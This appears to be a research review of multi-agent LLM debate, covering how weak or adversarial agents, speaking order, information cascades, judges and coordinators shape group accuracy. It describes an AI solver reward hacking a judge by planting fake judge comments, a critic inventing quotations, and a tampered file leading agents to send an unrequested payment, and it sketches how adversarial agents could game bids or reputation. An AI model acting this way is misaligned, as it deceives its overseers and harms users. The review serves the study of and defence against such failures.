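Honest agents can also lower a group's accuracy. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, listed here from most to least able. The agents answered 100 questions from each of three sets, revised their answers twice and then voted. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote before and after debate, averaged over five runs.

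| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

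Replacing a Llama agent with the weaker Mistral agent lowered the final accuracy on general knowledge by 14.2 points. The group was already 9.8 points behind before discussion because the Mistral agent cast a worse vote, and debate widened the gap by another 4.4 points. The other two sets show the same pattern, with debate widening the gap by 3.4 to 3.6 points. The standard errors are mostly 2 to 4 points, so each increase is uncertain on its own, but all three go in the same direction. An honest weak agent therefore seems to do most of its harm through its vote, while persuasion accounted for a much larger share of the harm in many of Amayuelas and colleagues' groups.

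The Mistral agent made much less difference to two GPT-4o-mini agents, which ended 1.4 to 2.4 points below a group of three GPT-4o-mini agents. Debate even helped the group with one agent of each kind on two of the three sets, though that group never matched GPT-4o-mini working alone.

Across the experiments, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent with the right answer was most likely to abandon it when no other agent agreed. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would earn points only for correct answers, but this didn't reduce the harmful changes.

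An honest agent can do harm closer to an adversary's if it is often wrong and rarely changes its verdict. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes debates in which Grok-4.20-Fast revised its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, although it was among the least accurate of the three agents. Another agent, Qwen-VL, attributed 324 of its verdict changes to Grok's reasoning, while Grok attributed only 10 of its own to Qwen-VL's.

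### More rounds and more agents

Most of the damage happens early. In the Llama-3.1-70B group with an adversarial outsider, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 43.7% to 34.2% after one exchange and 24.4% after two, and ended at 21.8% after four. The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts this kind of levelling off when honest agents are somewhat stubborn.

Further discussion doesn't seem to undo the damage. Amayuelas and colleagues extended their debates to up to nine rounds and found that honest agents that had switched to a wrong answer did not switch back. Longer debates did help in *The Value of Variance* (2026), where a mixed group of five agents gained about 2 to 3 points of accuracy for every five extra rounds. More rounds may therefore help when agents can correct one another, but that doesn't mean they protect against an agent that never gives in.

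In a larger group, the adversarial agent's vote counts for less, but the agent may be just as persuasive. Suppose again that each honest agent is right with probability 0.7, and that the adversarial agent has a 0.2 probability of talking each correct honest agent out of its answer. The honest agents otherwise act independently.

| Group size | Adversarial agent only votes | It also persuades | Loss from persuasion (points) |
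|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.2% | 40.7% | 24.4 |
| 11 | 85.0% | 53.0% | 32.0 |
| 21 | 95.2% | 62.6% | 32.6 |

The larger groups are more accurate overall, but persuasion reduces their accuracy more because they start with more to lose. Amayuelas and colleagues also found that accuracy improved with group size, in groups of up to six, but still fell by a similar proportion during the debate. In practice, an adversarial agent may find it harder to persuade each member of a large group, because its message competes with many others.

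Even without an adversary, the evidence on how group size affects accuracy is mixed. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) covers studies in which accuracy peaked at four agents, fell between five and ten, or kept rising up to 20.

The proportion of peers who are wrong may matter more than the size of the group. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), one agent made a decision after hearing from five peers. Most models withstood one or two adversarial peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), ten peers who agreed often had no more influence than five. A single adversarial agent may therefore be most dangerous when it persuades a few honest agents early, because they then repeat its answer,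 making it the majority view.

### Stronger models and real tasks

The results of these experiments might not generalize well to the systems people use. Most of the experiments tested older models on questions with one correct answer, and the adversarial agents were ordinary models instructed to mislead. Real systems may run on better models, but they may also face better attackers and do work that is harder to check.

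Better models seem to resist adversarial agents more. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents, one to three of which were adversarial. With GPT-4o, at most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one, and debates of one, two and three rounds gave similar results. When three adversarial agents backed the same wrong answer, GPT-4o groups got wrong 28.3% of the questions they had answered correctly without an attack. This fell to 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. However, a coordinator made the final decision in these groups. Under majority voting, the three adversarial agents would have won every time, even if both honest agents had resisted.

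Resistance also depends on how hard the question is for the model. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models that could reliably solve a set of tasks gave in to the group 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in a classic experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. But each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. Hussain and Nielbo found that a model's accuracy, but not its size, predicted its resistance on multiple-choice questions. Even today's best models may therefore be vulnerable on problems at the limit of their ability, where people are most likely to want a second opinion.

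Multiple-choice tests don't necessarily exaggerate the danger. When Hussain and Nielbo's models answered factual questions in their own words, four peers giving the same wrong answer made them adopt it on 71.0% of the questions they had first got right. The open-ended format may not be the main reason for this high rate, because the rate was also high (54.8%) on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Some of the right answers to those were probably lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping.

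The effect of the attacker's skill is harder to assess. Nilayam and colleagues varied the adversarial agent's messages from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, and the flip rate among GPT-4.1 agents stayed between 5.4% and 10.0% without a clear trend. This suggests that an agent can cause harm just by sticking to a wrong answer. But errors in mathematics are fairly easy to check, so better arguments may matter more in other subjects. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that an agent trained to persuade did more damage than one that was only instructed to, and that training the honest agents to resist largely removed the effect.

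Making models conform less can also make them reject correct answers from peers, though. Hussain and Nielbo tested the strongest of several published methods for reducing conformity. On general-knowledge questions, it raised the share of right answers that models kept under pressure by 7.9 points, but lowered the share of right answers they accepted from peers by 15.3 points. Having the models reason step by step before answering improved both figures, but only in subjects where they could work out the answer.

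The biggest gap between these tests and deployed systems may be that deployed agents also take actions. Liu and colleagues found that debate usually weakened attacks on answers to factual questions, compared with the same attacks on a single agent. But on office tasks, such as handling email and bank accounts, debate made the attacks' effects worse in 11 of 12 comparisons. In one case, the user had asked only to change an address, but an attacker had tampered with a file the agents read. At first, two of the five agents recommended also making a payment. After one round of debate, all five did, and the coordinator sent the money. A single agent that read the same material changed the address and paid nothing.

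## Does it matter who speaks first?

In sequential debate, only the first answer is independent of the others, so a mistake by the first speaker can spread through the whole group, even if all the agents are honest and reason correctly.

Suppose five honest agents must choose between answers A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Each agent has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each speaks once, after hearing the earlier answers but not the clues behind them.

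1. The first agent's clue points to A, so it answers A.
2. The second agent can infer the first agent's clue from its answer. If its own clue also points to A, it answers A. If its clue points to B, the two clues cancel out, and the example assumes that it then follows its own clue and answers B.
3. Suppose the second agent answered A. The third agent now knows of two clues for A, which make the odds of A (0.7 ÷ 0.3)², or 5.4 to 1. If its own clue points to B, the odds fall to 2.3 to 1, which still favours A. It therefore answers A whatever its clue.
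4. The fourth agent knows that the third would have answered A in any case, so it learns nothing from that answer. It is in the same position as the third agent and also answers A, and so does the fifth.

Economists call this an information cascade, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch set out the theory in 1992. A general condition for it appears in *Steering the Herd* (2025). Let b be the probability of A given only what the earlier answers reveal, and let q be the accuracy of the next agent's clue. The agent's answer depends on its clue as long as:

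1 − q ≤ b ≤ q

Outside this range, the clue has no effect on the answer, and the group stops learning from its members. In the example, b is 0.7 after one answer for A, which is on the boundary. After two, b is 0.845, and the cascade begins.

The first two agents are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, and the process starts again with the third agent. A long sequence therefore ends in a wrong cascade with probability 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5%. Adding agents hardly reduces this risk, whereas it makes a simultaneous vote much more accurate:

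| Group size | Agents vote at once | Agents answer in turn, then count the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 84.5% |

When agents answer in turn, the first speaker has more influence than a single voter in a simultaneous vote. In a group of 21, changing the first answer from wrong to right raises the group's chance of being right by 36 percentage points, while changing one ballot raises it by 3. In a group of five, the same change raises it by 39 points for the first answer, 18 for the last answer, and 26 for a ballot.

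An adversarial agent therefore does the most harm when it speaks first. If one of the five agents always gives the wrong answer and the others assume it is honest, the group is right 54.9% of the time when that agent speaks first, 65.2% when all five vote simultaneously, and 69.6% when it speaks last. Speaking last gives the agent even less influence than voting here, because the others have often settled on an answer by then and none of them answers after it.

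This theory assumes that agents hear answers without reasons. If each agent also passed on its clue, the last speaker would know all 21 clues and could be right 97.4% of the time. Language models usually explain their answers, so the theory should fit them best when they see only the others' answers.

### Cascades among language models

A running tally gives agents this kind of information. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. They tested 13 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent picked four titles from a list of 48 new songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

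For each model, one group of 1,440 agents chose songs without any information about the others. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Eight of these groups saw the songs in random order, and the other eight saw them with the most popular first.

The first 30 agents had a lasting effect. Their recommendations predicted those of the next 690 agents better than the songs' popularity in the uninformed group did, for all 13 models with the sorted list and for 12 with the random list. Groups running on the same model with the same songs and instructions also ended up with different favourites.

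Groups of people in the original experiment recovered from a bad start better than the language models did. In 15 of 16 groups, the second half of the choices matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than the first half did. The models showed no consistent recovery, and with the sorted list their average change was close to zero. They might still have recovered over a longer sequence of choices.

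More capable models strayed less from their independent choices. With the sorted list, GPT-5 strayed about as far as people did, while the small Gemma 3 4B strayed more than eight times as far. The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to real songs, chose how many to sample and downloaded the ones they liked. The experiment measured the combined influence of 30 early agents on a matter of taste, so it can't show how far one agent could lead a group away from a correct answer.

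### A strong agent first or last

Xu and colleagues tested this more directly by changing only the speaking order in debates between one strong agent and two weak ones. They used ten pairings of a weaker and a stronger model and 798 questions from four sets. In each debate, the three agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority of their last answers decided the outcome.

| Measure | Strong agent last | Strong agent first |
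|---|---|---|
| Disagreements won by the strong agent | 58.8% | 79.8% |
| Group's accuracy | 66.4% | 68.8% |

Accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, even though influence shifted by 21 points. Only about 45% of the questions count towards the influence measure, so the shift means that the winner changed on roughly 9 questions in every 100. On most of those 9, either both answers were wrong or gains on some questions offset losses on others.

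The weak agents also contributed to the groups' accuracy. Alone, the strong models were right 62.3% of the time and the weak ones 41.3%, but the groups did better than the strong model whichever spoke first. This may be why increasing the strong agent's influence didn't always help when Xu and colleagues changed how agreeable the agents were. But telling a strong agent that spoke last to be more agreeable lowered its influence by 11.1 points and the group's accuracy by 5.1 points.

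Speaking order mattered less when the two models were further apart in ability. For every 10-point increase in the gap between their solo accuracies, the strong agent lost about 4 points less influence by speaking last. A much stronger agent can apparently persuade the others even when it speaks last.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of speaking first, because a strong agent that speaks last faces two weak agents that may already agree with each other. The second weak agent has heard the first, so it may agree partly because of what the first said. Putting the strong agent in the middle would help separate these effects. In all ten pairings, the strong model was one of two versions of Google's Gemini Flash, so other strong models might behave differently.

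A first-speaker advantage also appears in debates between two opposing sides. In *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), the agent that opened the debate won significantly more often than chance, whichever side it was on.

Speaking first can lead an agent to reveal more private information. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents arrange meetings without seeing one another's calendars. The first speaker often set the terms by proposing times or ruling them out. It also revealed more about its calendar, as measured by how much the other agents' beliefs about it changed (4.71 time slots, compared with 3.78 for later speakers). First speakers did not get a better deal, since their calendars were disrupted about as much as those of later speakers.

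### The same model in two protocols

Sachdeva and van Nuenen had models debate 1,000 personal disputes and found that how much an agent gives way in synchronous debate does not reliably predict how it will behave when agents speak in turn. In the synchronous two-model debates, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% of debates with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41% of debates.

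In sequential debate, GPT-4.1 became the most conformist of the three models. The table shows how much each kind of exposure to a verdict multiplies the odds that a model chooses it. The last column covers DeepSeek-V3.2, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested separately.

| Exposure to the verdict | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chose it in the last round | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 | 9.87 |
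| It came up in an earlier round (each time) | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| It came up earlier in the same round (each time) | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 | 0.50 |

If a model is equally likely to choose either of two verdicts and another agent then gives one of them, by these figures GPT-4.1 would choose that verdict 90% of the time, Gemini 84%, Claude 51% and DeepSeek 33%. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek have about the same tendency to keep their own earlier verdicts, but a previous speaker's verdict makes GPT-4.1 more likely to choose it and DeepSeek less likely.

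GPT-4.1 probably behaves this way because it sticks to a verdict once it has given one. In synchronous debate, it gives its first verdict before reading any others, whereas in sequential debate it may read another agent's verdict before giving its own.

Speaking order had a large effect on how quickly GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed. When both answered at once, they gave the same first verdict in 66% of disputes. They agreed in the first round almost 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. Claude may sometimes have reacted against GPT-4.1's verdict, which would not show in its average odds ratio of 1.03.

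The first speaker's influence also depended on who came next. In debates among all three models, GPT-4.1 led the group to clear the person who had posted the dispute in over 70% of cases when it spoke first and Claude spoke last. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. That fits the theory of cascades, in which the first answer becomes influential when the second speaker agrees with it. These disputes have no correct verdict, though, so we can't tell from the results which order led to better judgements.

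### Speaking later and appearing later

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, concluded that agents in later positions have more influence. This seems to contradict the findings above, but they changed the order in which agents read finished answers, not the order in which agents wrote them.

In the main tests, ten copies of one model first answered a question independently. Each copy then read the others' answers in a list and revised its own. When the right answers came at the end of the list, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 41.2% to 64.0%. The stronger GPT-4o-mini gained less, from 87.2% to 90.4%. Putting the right answers first worked less well, so grouping them together doesn't fully explain the gain.

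In a more extreme test on three questions, agents read 40 answers on one side, then a growing number on the other. About 20 later answers were enough to offset the 40 earlier ones.

When a list presents answers that the agents have already written, an answer's position can only affect how much weight a reader gives it. In a sequential debate, moving an agent also changes what the later agents write. By the time the last agent speaks, the others may already have adopted the first agent's answer, leaving the last agent to argue against several agents instead of one.

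Speaking early and speaking last can both increase an agent's influence in the same debate. Speaking last should help because the others read that agent's message most recently when the next round starts. In Xu and colleagues' debates, the advantage of speaking early was evidently larger.

Whoever chooses the order in which agents read answers gains influence. An adversarial agent that could put its answer last for every reader might gain a lot, particularly among weak models. Zhang and colleagues propose putting the answer that most agents agree on last. This raised accuracy by up to 9.6 points, but usually by much less. It also strengthens the majority, so it would work against a lone agent with the right answer.

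### What agents see within a round

A protocol can have agents speak in turn but show them only part of the discussion. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* compares protocols in which three agents, running on models with 3 to 21 billion parameters, forecast the effect of world events on inflation. In one version, each agent saw only what the others had said earlier in the same round; in another, only what they had said in the previous round.

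Agents that saw the current round referred to one another slightly more often, but this difference and the difference in how far their forecasts converged could both have been due to chance. The order of speakers was random in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether seeing the current round gives the first speaker more influence. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's results are better evidence that it can, at least for models that conform as readily as GPT-4.1 did.

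In a third version, a judge ranked the agents after the first round, gave the better ones a higher chance of speaking early and silenced the worst. This led to much more agreement, but that may be partly because leaving out one of three forecasts can reduce the spread even if no agent changes its forecast.

### Letting agents interrupt

A first speaker usually gets to finish a whole argument before anyone can object. In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) tested whether interruptions could stop a mistake earlier. Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, discussed 1,000 general-knowledge questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Each copy began with a prepared answer, and the researchers controlled how many were wrong. Each debate ended after 500 tokens of public discussion.

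One study compared three ways of taking turns. In the first, the agents spoke in a fixed order, beginning with an agent that had a wrong answer. In the second, the agents rated how urgently they needed to speak, from 0 to 9, and the agent with the highest rating went next. In the third, the agents also rated their urgency, but the speaker revealed only one sentence at a time, and if another agent interrupted, the rest of the speech was lost.

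| Turn-taking | Accuracy with one agent wrong at first | Accuracy with two agents wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 68.7% | 37.2% |
| Bids for each turn | 73.8% | 43.7% |
| Bids and interruptions | 79.2% | 49.5% |

Interruptions did more good than harm. When two agents started with wrong answers, 15.2% of interruptions led a listener from a wrong answer to a right one, and 7.1% did the reverse. But their value seemed to depend on timing. Early interruptions by agents with the right answer were often more persuasive than those by agents with a wrong one, but this was no longer true once the agents had used most of the token budget.

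The gap between the fixed order and the bids is harder to interpret, because the fixed order always put a wrong agent first. The gap shows how much harm a wrong first speaker can do when the other agents are unsure. When one agent started out wrong, the other two were always right at first, but their accuracy dropped to about 60% early in the debate before partly recovering. An immediate vote would have given the right answer on all these questions, so every form of discussion made the group less accurate on them.

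Bidding also has a weakness that Kimura and colleagues did not test. The agents rate their own urgency, so an adversarial agent could bid 9 on every turn and cut off any agent that had the right answer. Limiting each agent's interruptions would reduce this risk, but it would also restrict an honest agent that had several mistakes to correct.

### Speaking order among people

Human groups seem to have a similar problem. Their decisions often depend more on who speaks first than on who is best informed, according to Xu and colleagues, who cite Weisband's (1992) research on face-to-face and computer-based groups.

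A simple model shows how this can happen without anyone reasoning about other people's clues. Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq (2018), in *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions*, simulated groups of three people who had to estimate a number. Whenever one person speaks, each listener moves part of the way towards the speaker's current estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (speaker's estimate − old estimate)

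Suppose three people each speak once, and listeners give the speaker's estimate a weight of 0.2 when they update their own. The first speaker's starting estimate then makes up 37% of the group's final average, and the last speaker's makes up 30%. With a weight of 0.5, these shares become 54% and 17%. The first speaker has more influence because the later speakers pass on part of the first estimate along with their own.

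Over many discussions, however, speaking late can increase a person's influence. Moussaïd and colleagues also let the simulated people adjust the weights they gave one another after each of 100 discussions, based on how accurate the others had seemed. The simulated people judged one another by the first estimate each had voiced. Late speakers had already improved their estimates by listening, so they seemed more skilled than they were and were given more weight in later discussions.

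This result comes from a simulation, so it is a prediction about people, not evidence of how they behave. The same thing could happen in a group of AI agents that keeps a record of who was right. An adversarial agent could build a good reputation by speaking last and repeating the group's answer, then use that reputation when it mattered. To prevent this, the group should base its record on the answers agents gave before they heard anyone else.

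### Random order, rotation and independent answers

A random speaking order prevents an adversarial agent from choosing its place, but the first speaker is just as influential in a given debate. If a coin toss had decided between Xu and colleagues' two orders, the strong agent would have won about 69% of disagreements and the groups would have been right 67.6% of the time, halfway between the two results. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between a fixed and a random order of finished answers. A random order therefore makes influence fairer over many questions but doesn't make the group more accurate.

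Rotating which agent speaks first spreads the first turn more evenly than random ordering when there are only a few questions. But rotation is predictable, so an adversarial agent can wait for an important question on which it speaks first. Rotating the order between rounds of one debate probably helps less, because every agent has heard the first answer by the time the second round begins.

Another option is to choose the order by ability. A chair might ask the least expert member to speak first, so that the expert doesn't sway the others. Whether this helps depends on how good the expert is. Take a group of three in which two agents are right 70% of the time and the expert is right with probability p. All three know this, and they follow the same reasoning as in the cascade example. If the expert speaks first, the others copy its answer. If it speaks last, its answer decides the majority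 only when the other two disagree:

accuracy with the expert first = p

accuracy with the expert last = 0.49 + 0.42 × p

The group is equally accurate whether the expert speaks first or last when the expert is right about 84.5% of the time. An expert that is right 80% of the time should speak last, which raises the group's accuracy from 80% to 82.6%. One that is right 95% of the time should speak first, because speaking last would lower the group's accuracy to 88.9%. A designer would therefore need to know which agent is best and by how much. The agent that speaks first would also do the most damage if someone had tampered with it.

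Better evidence supports having agents answer independently first. Each agent answers before reading any other agent's answer, as in synchronous debate, and discussion starts afterward. This prevents a cascade in the first round and gives a model like GPT-4.1 its own answer to defend in the discussion. Delphi and other structured methods for human groups start the same way. The method usually requires only one extra answer per agent. The protocol should also hide any running tally until every agent has answered, then show each agent the answers in a different random order.

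Having agents answer independently before a discussion doesn't remove the first speaker's advantage if they then take turns. In Kimura and colleagues' study, all the agents had starting answers and could read one another's, but a wrong agent that spoke first still drew many of the others away from the right answer. The agents ran on a small model and discussed questions on which it was uncertain, so more capable models may be harder to sway. Unless a group can rely on that, it is safer to have the agents respond simultaneously in later rounds too, or to accept the initial majority answer when the majority is clear.

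## Does a judge or coordinator contain influence or concentrate it?

A group of agents can let a judge decide instead of counting votes. The judge may follow a debate, compare separate answers or read a shared board. A coordinator assigns tasks, passes information between the other agents and often writes the final answer. Either one can stop another agent's error from reaching the outcome, but its own errors can do more damage than any other agent's because usually no one checks them.

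Suppose one of five agents becomes the judge and the other four answer independently. Each honest agent is right 70% of the time. If the adversarial agent is among the four, at least one of the three honest agents gives the right answer 97.3% of the time. If the judge picks the right answer with probability q when someone has given it, the group's accuracy is 0.973 × q. A majority vote of all five is right 65.2% of the time, so the judge does better than the vote if q is above 67%.

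If the judge is the adversarial agent, the group is always wrong. When each of the five agents is equally likely to be the adversarial one, accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.973 × q, and q must be above 84% to beat the vote. A judge therefore helps most when designers can ensure it is honest, for example by supplying the judge themselves when outsiders supply the other agents.

### Two-sided debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable agents argue for opposite answers, and a judge, who may know much less than either, decides which one won. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the agents as breaking a hard question down until they reach a disagreement the judge can settle.

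A judge with only one adviser has nothing to set against that adviser's persuasive skill. With two equally skilled opponents, the skill on each side should cancel out, and any advantage of the truth should decide the matter. Irving and colleagues assumed that there is such an advantage because lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simple model shows what this requires:

odds that the right side wins = advantage of the truth × (honest side's skill ÷ dishonest side's skill)

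If a judge picks the right side 80% of the time when the debaters are equally skilled, the truth has a 4-to-1 advantage. A dishonest debater four times as skilled as the honest one would cancel that advantage, and the judge would be right only half the time.

Differences in skill can be that large. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had four models argue legal questions before model judges. The stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time. A 90% win rate means odds of 9 to 1. In the simple model, that would cancel out the truth's advantage even for a judge that is right 90% of the time when the advocates are equally skilled.

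Debate may favor the truth partly because models argue better for what they already believe, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found with a model as judge. But that experiment did not measure whether the judge reached the right answer, and an agent that believes something false would have the same advantage. A debater can also gain influence without winning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a debate may confirm the right claim while one side steers how the judge interprets the evidence, which can affect later decisions.

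### Do judges follow the better argument?

Khan and colleagues (2024) provided early support for debate by showing that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Making the debaters more persuasive further improved the judges' accuracy. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the benefit shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters supplying evidence. This is deserved influence, but it doesn't show that judges can tell a good argument from a bad one.

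In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges that saw at least as much evidence as the debaters but knew less. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the human judges began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy stayed about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after) among people who instead read advice from a single expert model, which argued for an assigned answer. Random guessing would have brought the debate group up to 50%, so their final accuracy was only about 8 points better than chance.

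Model judges gained less. The table shows their accuracy before and after they read the same kind of debate.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so a debate could lower their accuracy more than raise it. Gemma, the smallest judge, did no better than chance after reading both sides, although the same model argued each side with the same number of words.

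Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation of why debate helps some model judges and not others. In their debates, one agent proposes a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a judge decides whether the solution is right. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions.

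In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that both conditions would matter, because a critic no better than the judge has little to add, and a judge that doesn't check the critic's claims can't tell whether the critic's influence is deserved.

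### When one side learns to fool the judge

Agents that train against a fixed judge can learn to fool it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The reward depended on the judge's verdict, so the model could earn it by solving problems or by fooling the judge. Without an opponent, it increasingly learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or a critic.

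Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near the peak instead of falling as training went on. The critic therefore limited the solver's undeserved influence on the judge.

But the critic could also gain undeserved influence. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable but did not help the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues, whose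 models did not train against the judge, also found that replies made no measurable difference.

An agent arguing for a false answer is most likely to win when the opposing agent doesn't rebut it. In Agarwal and Khanna (2025), *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, one agent explained the right answer to a question neutrally, and another defended a common falsehood with emotion and complete confidence. Each spoke once, and a third copy of the same model judged. The five models tested had 3 to 14 billion parameters. Even the smaller ones produced false arguments that won, and the judge was often confident in those verdicts.

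To capture that confidence, Agarwal and Khanna used a weighted measure:

weighted override rate = judge's confidence summed over wrong verdicts ÷ judge's confidence summed over all verdicts

The rate weights each verdict by the judge's confidence. If a judge gives two wrong verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 and eight right ones with a confidence of 0.5, the rate is 1.8 ÷ 5.8, or 31%, although only 20% of its verdicts are wrong. For most models, the rate was lowest when the two agents could write 90 to 120 words each. For several models, it rose again with longer answers, which fits the critic's success with long objections in Kenton and colleagues' early runs.

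In this design, only the false advocate was instructed to persuade, and the honest agent could not reply. Irving and colleagues' debate is meant to remove that advantage, so the result is weak evidence against two-sided debate. However, the design resembles many real groups, in which honest agents report what they found and don't expect an opponent. Judges can also be misled without a debate. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive wording, such as appeals to authority or emotion, to solutions of math problems. All 14 model judges were susceptible and often gave wrong solutions higher scores. Changing the judges' instructions removed only part of the effect.

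### More than one judge

A panel spreads the judge's influence over several agents. When Carro and colleagues combined individual human verdicts into confidence-weighted group votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the case with one another after the debate did not improve the human judges' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Panels of model judges gained little from voting, and discussion among them could do harm. Carro and colleagues gave some judges a true background belief and others a false one, so the panels started out divided. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges with the true belief who were in the minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while minority judges with the false belief adopted the majority's right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven drawn from different models, minority judges gave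 up the right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

A panel of copies of one model may therefore offer little protection from an advocate that has found a weakness in that model. A panel of different models that votes without discussion is probably safer when designers can't tell in advance whether the judges would correct or mislead one another.

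### Two opposite results for hierarchies

Two studies of coordinators seem to contradict each other. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six existing systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. The researchers made one agent in each system faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle errors or by inserting errors into its messages. Hierarchies, in which a higher-level agent oversees others, lost the least performance. Flat groups, in which agents talk as equals, lost more, and linear groups, in which each agent passes its work to the next, lost the most.

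In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged messages instead of agents. Across 100 tasks, such as browsing websites and repairing software, they made messages disappear, arrive late or arrive with missing, outdated or altered content. In these tests, the hierarchy almost always failed, and the flat group did far better than the other two.

| | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
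|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | One agent's work | One message between agents |
| What the top agent saw in a hierarchy | Several agents' versions of the work | One worker's evidence, by one path |
| Meaning of "flat" | Agents talk to one another as equals | A chain with an extra direct path from the worker to the final agent |
| Result for hierarchies | 5.5% of performance lost | 3.2% of tasks completed |
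| Result for flat groups | 10.5% lost | 53.0% completed |
| Result for linear groups | 23.7% lost | 3.3% completed |

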